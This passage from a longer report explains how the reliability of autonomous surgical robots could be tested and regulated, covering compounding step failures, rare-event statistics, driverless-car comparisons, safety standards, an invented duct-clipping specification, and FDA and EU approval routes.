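An operation is a sequence of steps, so small failure rates add up. If a robot has to complete 29 steps in a row, as in one laboratory experiment, and succeeds at each with probability 0.99 regardless of how the others went, its chance of completing them all is 0.99^29, or about 75%. To reach 90% overall, it needs a success rate of about 99.6% at each step. To keep the overall failure rate to 0.3%, it can fail only about once in 10,000 steps.

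Testing the steps separately can show as much about the overall failure rate as testing whole operations, but only if each step goes as well in a real operation as it did on its own. Suppose each of the 29 steps succeeds in all 1,000 of its trials. The rule of three puts each step's failure rate below 0.3%, but chaining the 29 bounds gives an overall failure rate of up to 8.3%. Most of that figure comes from assuming the worst about every step at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Analysed together, the same trials put the sum of the 29 failure rates below 0.3%, which is the bound that 1,000 whole operations without a failure would give.

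A robot that can notice and repair its errors is much more likely to finish than the simple product implies. If it succeeds at a step with probability s on the first attempt and repairs a share r of its errors, it completes the step with probability 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). Its chance of completing all 29 steps is then as follows.

| First-attempt success at each step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
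|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| 99% | 75% | 86% | 97% |

A robot that repairs nine in ten of its errors therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. This favours designs that can retry a failed action, such as a missed grip on a clip, and is one reason why a low first-attempt success rate need not disqualify a robot. But a robot can't undo some errors, such as a cut through the main bile duct. If it errs at 1% of steps and one error in twenty is irreversible, about 1.4% of operations will end with irreversible damage even if it repairs every other error. That is nearly five times the surgeons' rate of duct injury. A useful test would therefore report irreversible errors separately.

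When steps are not independent, the robot may complete more or fewer operations than the product of its per-step success rates suggests. Suppose that 90% of patients are easy and the robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps on them, while the other 10% are hard and it succeeds at 90.9%. The average is still 99% per step, but the robot completes about 88% of operations, rather than the 75% expected if steps were independent, because the errors are concentrated in the hard patients. It completes only 6% of operations on those patients. In other cases, dependence between steps lowers the overall completion rate. A badly placed clip may leave no room for the next one, or bleeding at one step may cover the camera at the next, so success rates measured from a clean start are too high.

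Dependence between failures also makes it harder for a robot to correct its mistakes. The scar tissue that led the robot to the wrong duct may also hide the mistake from the software meant to catch it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem with backup programs. Some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so when one program fails, a second program written by different people is more likely than usual to fail too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

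### Failure rates too low to test

Some machines have to be far more reliable than surgeons. Critical systems in airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testing a single system enough to show this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but the wait can still be too long to be practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once. One failure would still give them only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

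Engineers have tried to avoid this by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which six programs improved as their faults were removed. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over six stages. They fitted a trend and found that this program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

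Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

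They offer a rule of thumb too. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give only even odds of another thousand without one. The exact formula depends on how one represents having no prior opinion, but Littlewood and Strigini show that other reasonable choices don't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also states that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such levels.

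Gallbladder surgery doesn't need nearly this much reliability. A large clinical study, though not a small one, could measure a rate of three injuries per thousand. Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as an example of work in which people fail so often that a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk. People who cite the impossibility results against surgical robots are therefore applying a standard meant for airliners, and the results don't show that testing such robots is impossible.

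Driving falls between the two. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, the equation for failure-free tests gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report, though robotaxis have since driven far more.

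The 275 million miles is a minimum that depends on several assumptions. The cars must cause no deaths during the test, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The software, roads and traffic must stay the same throughout. The death rate for human drivers must also be fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and includes motorcycles and lorries. Answering stricter questions takes much more driving.

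| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no such event in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) discusses their report and quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who thinks the conclusion is right if accident-free mileage is the only evidence. However, the table shows that data on crashes accumulate more than a hundred times faster than data on deaths, and a developer might have other evidence as well.

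### Problems that nobody has seen yet

So far the calculations have treated all failures alike. But a robot's record also contains information about how many kinds of problem are still to come. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, the *Good–Turing estimate*, gives a surprisingly simple answer:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total cases seen.

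If surgeons record 1,000 operations, sort them into kinds and find 40 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next operation will be of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because, when each recorded operation is compared with the other 999, exactly 40 are of a kind that does not appear among them.

The estimate assumes that patients keep arriving from the same population and that someone has decided what counts as a kind of case. If surgeons sort operations only by whether the gallbladder is inflamed, they will soon have seen every kind, but if they sort by every measurement, each patient is a new kind. It is more useful to group cases by the response they call for.

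A competent robot might treat most new kinds of cases correctly because they resemble cases it knows. But if 4% of patients present something new, as estimated, a robot that injured 7.5% of those patients would reach the surgeons' average injury rate of 0.3% even if it never injured anyone else.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, argues that the kinds of dangerous surprise that testing never reveals may account for most of the risk. Koopman (2018) compares two invented worlds in which a car meets such a surprise every million miles on average and its developers test it for a billion miles. In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion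 miles. The developers see about 1,000 of them, or 1%. Even if they fix every one they see, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, because the other 99,000 kinds remain.

Statisticians say the second world has a *heavy tail*, meaning that its rare events are each negligible but so numerous that together they matter. Testing turns up about 1,000 surprises in each world, so the two can't be told apart by their failure rates. They can be told apart by the Good–Turing estimate, because almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once in the first world and nearly all of them do in the second. A developer who keeps a careful list of surprises can therefore tell whether fixing them is likely to be worthwhile, at least if the categories are sensible.

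Whether surgical cases mostly repeat or keep presenting new combinations of features is an empirical question. Developers would soon see each of the common anatomical variants many times, but twenty features that are each either present or absent allow over a million combinations, and a familiar feature can require a different response when it appears alongside different ones. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example in which a person, a pole and a stop sign are each ordinary, but the way they are combined changes what a car should do. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross the road, whereas a construction worker holding one on a loose pole wants the car to stay put until the worker turns the sign around.

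The heavy-tail argument is weakest where it assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. A change that makes a car slow down for anything it can't identify might deal with thousands of kinds at once, and a surgeon who stops when the anatomy is unclear doesn't need to know every possible reason. Koopman partly accepts this. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends looking for broad classes of unusual situation, making cars robust to novelty and giving them a way to detect surprises. He objects to relying on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He has since added that retraining on a known problem may not fix it. He speculates that this is because some newer systems learn the whole path from camera image to steering at once, which makes a particular fault hard to find and correct.

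### Counting what is already known

Testers may not need this many tests, because they rarely start with no evidence. They may have results from animal tissue, simulations, earlier models of the robot and a detailed inspection of the design. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results by starting from a *prior*, which states how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using all this information is better than deliberately choosing a pessimistic bound, because pessimistic figures can lead to poor decisions later.

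The danger is that the conclusion may come entirely from the prior and not from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which testers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The testers essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they begin.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is meant to limit this danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, because nobody can justify in detail a probability for every possible rate. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

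Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a robot's injury rate is no higher than 0.1% and wants to become 95% sure that it is no higher than 0.3%. In the least favourable case, all the optimistic 80% sits at exactly 0.1%, and all the remaining 20% sits just above 0.3%, where a dangerous robot is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n operations without an injury, the odds that the robot is acceptable are

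(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.999 / 0.997)^n.

Each injury-free operation raises the odds by only about 0.2%. The assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 780 such operations. Other starting beliefs would require very different numbers of operations.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Injury-free operations needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,470 |
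| 80% | 780 |
| 90% | 370 |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows what to watch for, since an assessor with that much initial confidence has assumed the conclusion. In the first row the assessor needs more operations than the rule of three demands, so conservative inference isn't simply a way to make testing cheaper. (The two methods also mean different things by 95%. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this robot, while the classical one describes how often the testing method would be wrong.)

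Strong initial confidence needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose previous products all met their target. If an observer starts with no opinion of the company and sees n successes in n products, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five robots that met the target, the sixth has a 6/7 chance, or 86%, which would reduce the required test to about 575 operations. But the company would have needed about 3,000 injury-free operations with each of those five robots to establish that its injury rate was below 0.1%. Expert analysis of a design is not a reliable substitute for this testing, because Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

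In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) relax the assumption that outcomes are independent. They work out what an assessor can conservatively claim if a failure on one run may change the chance of failure on the next. This is more realistic for a robot that treats similar patients one after another, but the assessor must say something about how strong the correlation might be.

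### Near misses and staged release

Another way to learn faster is to count dangerous situations as well as injuries. Suppose surgeons get into a dangerous situation in 6% of operations, for example by starting to clip the wrong duct, and one in twenty of these situations ends in injury, which gives the usual injury rate of 0.3%. A trial would need about 750 patients per group to detect a halving of the dangerous situations, compared with 15,660 per group to detect a halving of the injuries.

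The saving depends on near misses leading to injury at the same rate for robots and surgeons. If a robot got into danger half as often as surgeons but recovered less well, so that one dangerous situation in ten ended in injury instead of one in twenty, it would look twice as safe in the trial but injure just as many patients. Researchers can check the rates only by recording all near misses, including those that caused no injury, and following enough patients to see which near misses predict harm.

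In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a more practical approach, in which a developer watches a fleet closely, investigates every near miss and fixes the cause before a similar situation injures someone. They point out that this approach has to account for correlated edge cases. For example, if a hospital group switches to a new brand of clip and the robots misread its shape, hundreds of them may have the problem in the same week, before anyone can respond to the first warning.

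Staged release limits the damage from such surprises. The developer starts with a few operations and expands only if the results are good. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a formal version of this idea, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The evidence from each stage supports a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead, and safe operation in that period supports a prediction for the next.

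By Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, an observer with no initial opinion who has seen 900 operations without an injury can be 90% confident that the next 100 will also be free of injury. If they are, the observer can be equally confident about the next 111, and then about the 123 after that. Reaching 9,000 operations this way takes 22 stages. Each stage looks fairly safe, but the chance of completing all of them without an injury is only 900/9,000, or 10%. Testing in stages therefore means that relatively few patients are exposed before someone reviews the results, but it doesn't make an injury unlikely over the whole programme.

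This matters because a fleet can injure many patients quickly. At 500,000 operations a year, robots would perform about 41,000 in the 30 days over which the Swedish registry follows patients. If a fault raised the injury rate to 1%, about 410 of those patients would be injured, compared with about 120 at the surgeons' rate. Some duct injuries are discovered after 30 days, so the pause between stages may have to be longer. Staged release also depends on the early patients resembling the later ones. If the developer starts with easy patients and then admits harder ones, the early results provide little evidence about the harder ones.

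Kalra and Paddock favoured a similar approach for driving, with pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. They accepted that this would mean using the cars in public before anyone had proved them safe. Surgical robots would also have to be used on patients before anyone had proved them safe, so the people deciding whether to begin have to judge how much risk the first patients should take.

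### What an update does to the evidence

All the methods above assume that the robot stays the same during testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. But developers will want to change the software when they find something wrong with it.

A fix may remove one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the new version runs for a long time without trouble. They report that in some large systems, fixes eventually stop making the software more reliable on average, because the faults they introduce offset the ones they remove.

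Losses of confidence can add up even when each update is probably harmless. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident, after 1,000 injury-free operations, that a robot's injury rate is below 0.3%, and that each later update has a 5% chance of pushing the rate above that. After one update, the assessor's confidence is about 90%. After a year of monthly updates with no new evidence, it is about 51%. New operations would restore some of it, but the developer would have to do them fast enough to offset the updates.

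Engineers can keep more of the earlier evidence valid by changing one small, separate part of a system and showing that the change can't affect the rest. This is harder with a learned *policy*, the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements, because retraining usually adjusts a very large number of its internal settings at once. A developer can run the new policy on recordings of old operations to see what it would do differently, but a recording can't show how the tissue would have responded to a different movement. Leaving the software unchanged would preserve the evidence, but patients would still be exposed to every known fault.

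## How the required range and reliability are written down

To test whether a robot is "as safe as a surgeon", someone must first state which patients it will treat, what counts as harm, which surgeons it has to match and how many failures are too many. Medical device manufacturers make most of these choices for their own devices. International standards prescribe how to make and record them, and regulators then decide whether the device is good enough to sell.

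### From hazard to acceptable risk

Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for all medical devices. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes someone or something to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

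In gallbladder surgery, a clip applier is a hazard because it can squeeze any small tube shut. The situation becomes hazardous when scar tissue hides the anatomy and the robot puts the applier's jaws around the main bile duct. Harm follows if the jaws close. Manufacturers often estimate its probability in two parts:

probability of harm = probability of the hazardous situation × probability that it leads to harm.

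Suppose the jaws go around the wrong duct in one operation in 200, and in one in ten of those cases nothing stops them from closing. The probability of harm per operation is then 0.005 × 0.1, or 0.05%. Training the robot's policy better would reduce the first factor, and an automatic check before the clip closes would reduce the second.

The manufacturer compares each risk with its criteria for acceptability, adds protective measures where necessary and judges the risk that remains. ISO requires objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels. One company could set its limit for duct injury at 0.1% and another at 0.5%, and both could comply. A single limit would make little sense in a standard that covers both thermometers and heart pumps. Manufacturers still have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a regulator can refuse a device that does much worse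 than surgeons.

Judging hazards one at a time can hide the total risk. If a robot has 40 separate ways of injuring the bile duct, each with a probability of one in 10,000, it will injure about 0.4% of patients. That is more than surgeons injure, even though each risk in the company's table looks tiny. The 2019 edition therefore also requires manufacturers to set criteria for the overall remaining risk, although neither calculation can include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

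ISO 14971's closest equivalent to an operating domain is the *intended use*, which typically covers the medical condition, patient population, part of the body, user and surroundings. A manufacturer could write "adults who need their gallbladder removed", which would include everything from a floppy gallbladder to a gangrenous one. The standard doesn't cover the decision to use a device on a particular patient, and ISO notes that sometimes only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make it. A robot that replaced the practitioner would have to make that decision itself.

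### What the robot standards add

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 80601-2-77, *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), is the first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots. It adds to the general rules for medical electrical devices. Its requirements cover matters such as leaking current, overheating, collisions and the strength of moving parts. It also defines a *protective stop*, which halts the robot's movement but lets it resume afterwards. Either a person or the robot's software can trigger the stop.

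Two requirements in IEC 80601-2-77 concern performance during surgery. There must be no unacceptable risk if information essential to the operation degrades or if the robot's control of its instruments degrades. In *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019), Kiyoyuki Chinzei, who led the project, explains the reasoning by describing a loop in which the robot brings the surgeon information about the patient and carries the surgeon's movements back. The loop breaks if the camera image freezes or the robot's arm jerks.

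A robot can have a perfect image and perfectly accurate arms and still clip the wrong duct. If a surgeon is controlling the robot, that is the surgeon's mistake. If the robot is operating by itself, it may be the most important failure, and the requirements for image quality and arm accuracy don't cover it. The manufacturer would have to find and control that risk through the general process in ISO 14971.

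The omission follows from how the working group saw these machines. IEC records that regulators objected to the term "robot" because it implied that the equipment, rather than the surgeon, performed the operation. The group chose "robotically assisted surgical equipment" and agreed that it "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some level of control or supervision. The standard also covers machines that mill bone by themselves, but a surgeon has approved the plan and watches them work.

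IEC is revising the standard. The draft second edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), was open for public comment until 28 August 2026, and its scope still refers to "robotically assisted" equipment. IEC has been preparing a separate technical specification on equipment with a "level of autonomy" since September 2024.

For now, the main guidance on autonomy is IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report titled *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). It divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. If each function is assigned entirely to a person or to the machine, there are sixteen ways to share the work. To clip the cystic duct, for example, a robot might watch the camera and propose three places for the clip, the surgeon might pick one, and the robot might then place the clip. The report describes three methods of grading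 such arrangements and applies the ideas to six examples, including a bone-reshaping robot, a surgeon-controlled robot and an automated defibrillator.

This report includes guidance on whether operators will notice a malfunction and how quickly they can react, so Lee and colleagues seem too harsh in objecting that it concentrates on technical measures and neglects how people and robots work together. A more serious limitation is that the report is only guidance and does not oblige manufacturers to test robots on unusual patients.

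None of these documents states how often an operation must succeed, which anatomies a robot must handle or what minimum share of patients it must accept. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) calls for regulators to specify universal metrics for autonomous surgical robots. The surgeon Lenworth Jacobs wants standards like those that made flying safe, but *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) overstates the urgency by claiming that robot-assisted surgery has reached autonomy level 4. Lee and colleagues found no robot at that level among those the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023.

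A universal metric would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't determine what failure rate is acceptable. Someone would still have to decide whether to judge the robot against the average surgeon, the best surgeon or the one available that day.

### What carries over from driving

Standards for driverless cars deal more directly with range. SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, which might be limited to certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. It also grades systems from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car drives itself within its domain and, if something goes wrong, reaches a safe condition, such as a stop at the roadside, without relying on a person.

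A shuttle that follows one campus road in dry weather can be level 4, so the level means little unless the domain is also stated. J3016 requires this, while the surgical scale has similar levels but no such requirement. However, J3016 only defines terms. It sets no performance requirements, and the developer chooses the domain.

A driving system can often detect the edge of its domain before crossing it, because fog is visible and a map has boundaries. Khanna and colleagues contrast driving with surgery, where even routine operations bring unexpected findings, natural variation in anatomy and changes left by earlier procedures. They overstate how orderly driving is, but they are right that surgeons often have to start before they know what they will find, because scans miss many difficult gallbladders. A surgical robot therefore needs at least two checks that a patient is within its domain,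 one before the anaesthetic and another once the camera is inside, and some patients will fail only the second.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even when they work as designed. For example, a working camera may be unable to pick out a cyclist against a low sun. A surgical robot that clips the wrong duct despite a perfect image and accurate arms fails in the same way. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For the cystic duct, the groups might look like this.

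| | The robot copes | The robot is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | A short duct that the robot clipped correctly in tests | A duct alongside the main bile duct, which the robot confused with it in tests |
| Unknown to the developer | An untested variant that the robot happens to treat correctly | A combination of scarring and anatomy that nobody has considered |

The developer tries to shrink the right-hand column by redesigning the system or excluding the known dangers, and by searching for unknown ones in simulation and testing. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to set and justify the targets for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough.

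The sorting works for surgery too, but a well-known scenario can be impossible to recognise in a particular patient. Anatomists know about double-channelled ducts, and a developer could test a robot on models of them. But the surgeons who encountered one in an 18-year-old patient discovered the second channel only after cutting. A developer would therefore also have to record whether the robot can identify each known danger before it does something irreversible.

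UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman played a leading part in writing, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For a duct-clipping robot, the main claim might be that, within its domain, it injures no more patients than surgeons do. Supporting claims would be that it turns away unsuitable patients, identifies the duct correctly, stops when it can't, and leaves a surgeon enough time to take over.

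This structure exposes gaps that a table of hazards can hide. Eight successful pig operations would support part of the claim about identifying the duct, but a reader would see that they don't support the claim about taking over. UL 4600 also lists many problems that developers have to consider, and requires independent assessment. Like the other standards, it doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

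The FDA has already asked manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, to submit safety cases. But a safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. A surgical team could make the same mistake about a robot that has done well on several hundred easy patients.

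### A specification for clipping one duct

The following invented specification is for a robot that does one small part of a gallbladder removal. After a surgeon exposes the cystic duct, the robot places two clips on the side that stays in the body and one on the gallbladder side, then cuts the duct between them.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Adults having planned keyhole gallbladder removal; difficulty grade 1 or 2; critical view of safety achieved; at least 10 mm of duct visible and no more than 5 mm wide; named models of robot, camera and clip |
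| Exclusions | Acute inflammation; earlier surgery in the upper abdomen; known stones in the main bile duct; a third structure entering the gallbladder |
| Success threshold | With 95% confidence, main bile duct injury within 90 days in fewer than 0.1% of patients; task completed without help in at least 95% of accepted cases; at least 60% of arriving patients accepted |
| Stop conditions | Uncertain identity of the duct; view blocked for two seconds; unexpected resistance; bleeding or leaking bile; a clip that has moved |
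| Fallback | The robot holds still, and a surgeon at the table takes over within ten seconds; a surgeon who can open the abdomen stays until the end |

Even the length of the duct is hard to specify. Suppose the error in the robot's camera measurements is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm. An 8 mm duct will then appear to meet the 10 mm limit about 16% of the time. If the manufacturer required a measurement of 12 mm, only about 2% of 8 mm ducts would pass, but the robot would also reject half of all 12 mm ducts. The manufacturer has to decide how many suitable patients it is willing to turn away to exclude one unsuitable patient.

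The difficulty grade and the critical view depend on judgement. If a surgeon makes that judgement, the robot has taken over the clipping but not the work of dealing with unusual patients. If software makes it, the software needs its own specification and error rate. The exclusion list can name only problems that someone has foreseen and can see. For example, a rule against a third structure would not have excluded the patient with two channels inside one duct.

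The injury threshold is 0.1%, which is approximately the British surgeons' rate at grades 1 and 2. Their rate for all patients is higher. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 operations without an injury, and a robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would rarely achieve that. In practice, then, a robot has to be demonstrably safer than the surgeons to pass, when the aim was for it to be as safe. To avoid this, whoever writes the requirement has to state how much worse than a surgeon the robot could be and still pass.

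The threshold must also cover injuries from any cause. If the surgeon exposes the wrong tube and the robot clips it, either could be blamed, and an injury rate limited to "robot errors" would leave out the patient's injury.

The 60% minimum prevents the manufacturer from improving the results by accepting only the easiest patients. About 71% of the British patients would meet the grade limit. At the single hospital with the harder case mix, only 59% would, even before the other exclusions, so the same robot would fall short of the minimum there even if it performed just as well.

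"Uncertain identity" also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the robot is about to clip the wrong structure in 5 of 1,000 operations, and its warning system catches 95% of these errors but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other operations. About 50 of every 55 warnings will be false, and surgeons may start to ignore them. A higher threshold for warnings would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

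The fallback depends on when the robot stops. Before the first clip is placed, the robot can usually hold still safely while the surgeon looks. If the jaws are half closed around the duct, neither opening nor closing them is always right, so the specification needs a different instruction for each stage. Ten seconds may be a reasonable time for the surgeon to take over when the view is unclear, but it is much too long when an artery is bleeding. Only tests with surgeons can show whether they meet the time limits a manufacturer specifies.

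### What regulators require

*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, describes three routes by which a manufacturer can bring a surgical robot to market in the United States. In *510(k)* clearance, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as its predicate. The *De Novo* route is for devices with low to moderate risk and no predicate. *Premarket approval*, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices.

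When the FDA accepts a moderate-risk device through De Novo, it also writes *special controls*, which are requirements for that type of device. These can include specific tests, user training, label warnings or patient follow-up. Later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate and must meet the same controls. The first company to get a duct-clipping robot through De Novo would therefore help shape the rules for its competitors. If the FDA decided that special controls could not make such a robot reasonably safe, the company would need premarket approval instead.

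So far the FDA has treated surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, a precedent it set in 1993 with AESOP, a robot that held the camera for the surgeon. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 went through the 510(k) pathway and five through the De Novo pathway. Guzman and colleagues note that Versius, a robot that surgeons control from a console, went through De Novo for use in gallbladder removal.

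Critics of 510(k) worry about *predicate creep*, in which each new device differs a little from the last until the newest has little in common with the one the FDA first examined. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites a study which found that most recalls of AI-enabled devices involved recently cleared products with poor clinical validation, often from the 510(k) route. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine-learning features that didn't appear in the FDA's summary documents. They didn't establish why, but the omissions mean that the public record may not show what a robot's software does.

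Both groups, along with Khanna and colleagues, think that robots with more autonomy may belong in the high-risk class. This would bring closer scrutiny, but Lee and colleagues warn that the cost could shut out smaller companies and leave specialties with small markets neglected. They also acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure as well as on autonomy. Guzman and colleagues would put any technology that can independently start an irreversible action in their top tier and require randomised trials for it. For a clip applier, this is a better dividing line than autonomy level. But their examples for the tier include Versius and a miniature robot called MIRA, both of which surgeons control, so the line evidently needs a clearer definition.

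The FDA may also be limited in what it can decide, because it regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine largely to others. Lee and colleagues report concern that a robot making its own clinical decisions would count as practising medicine, and that medical societies would then have to help judge it.

In the European Union, manufacturers must meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent *notified body* checks their evidence. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Again, there is no general numerical limit. The regulation puts some treatment devices, such as closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators, in the highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. A robot that identifies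 a duct on camera and then decides to cut it might well fall under the same rule.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The duties cover risk management, training data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They were due to apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, surgical robots still have to meet the medical device regulation.

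### Devices that change after approval

Several recent critics argue that these rules assume a product that stays the same. Guzman and colleagues write that regulators designed their classification systems for devices with fixed functions. *Evolving surgical teams* reports that the vast majority of FDA-approved AI software has locked *weights*, the internal settings that training adjusts, and that the FDA must review the software again if the weights change. It also objects that manufacturers of surgical robots mostly follow general standards for medical devices, and it calls IEC 80601-2-77 a promising but insufficient step.

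The FDA handles changes to devices already on the market mainly through the *predetermined change control plan*. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans, and in December 2024 it issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test each one and what counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan also limits predicate creep, because a competitor claiming equivalence has to compare its device with the version that preceded the planned changes. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the developer planned and an assessor examined at the outset don't trigger a new assessment.

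Guzman and colleagues consider these plans an important advance but say that responsibility remains unclear when one company makes the robot and another the software. They also want better ways to detect *performance drift*, in which unaltered software becomes less accurate as patients or working practices change. Locked weights don't prevent drift, but they keep earlier test results relevant to the robot now in use, so the assumption of a fixed product is partly a safeguard.

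For the duct-clipping robot, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the policy on new recordings of grade 1 and 2 patients, provided the retrained policy identified the duct at least as accurately as before on a separate set of recordings. Extending the robot to acutely inflamed gallbladders would probably change its intended use and require a new application. Even after the permitted retraining, recordings can't show that the new version meets the injury threshold, and the manufacturer could hardly repeat the original test after every update. The plan therefore has to allow weaker evidence for the update than for the original robot, or limit the new version to a small number of closely watched patients at first.

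## Laboratory experiments with autonomous surgical robots

The duct-clipping robot in that specification is hypothetical, but laboratories have built several robots that perform steps of similar scope with nobody moving the instruments. Their headline success rates range from 25% to 100%. To interpret these rates, a reader has to know what people did before and during each run, and what the researchers counted as a success.

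### Stitching bowel in live pigs

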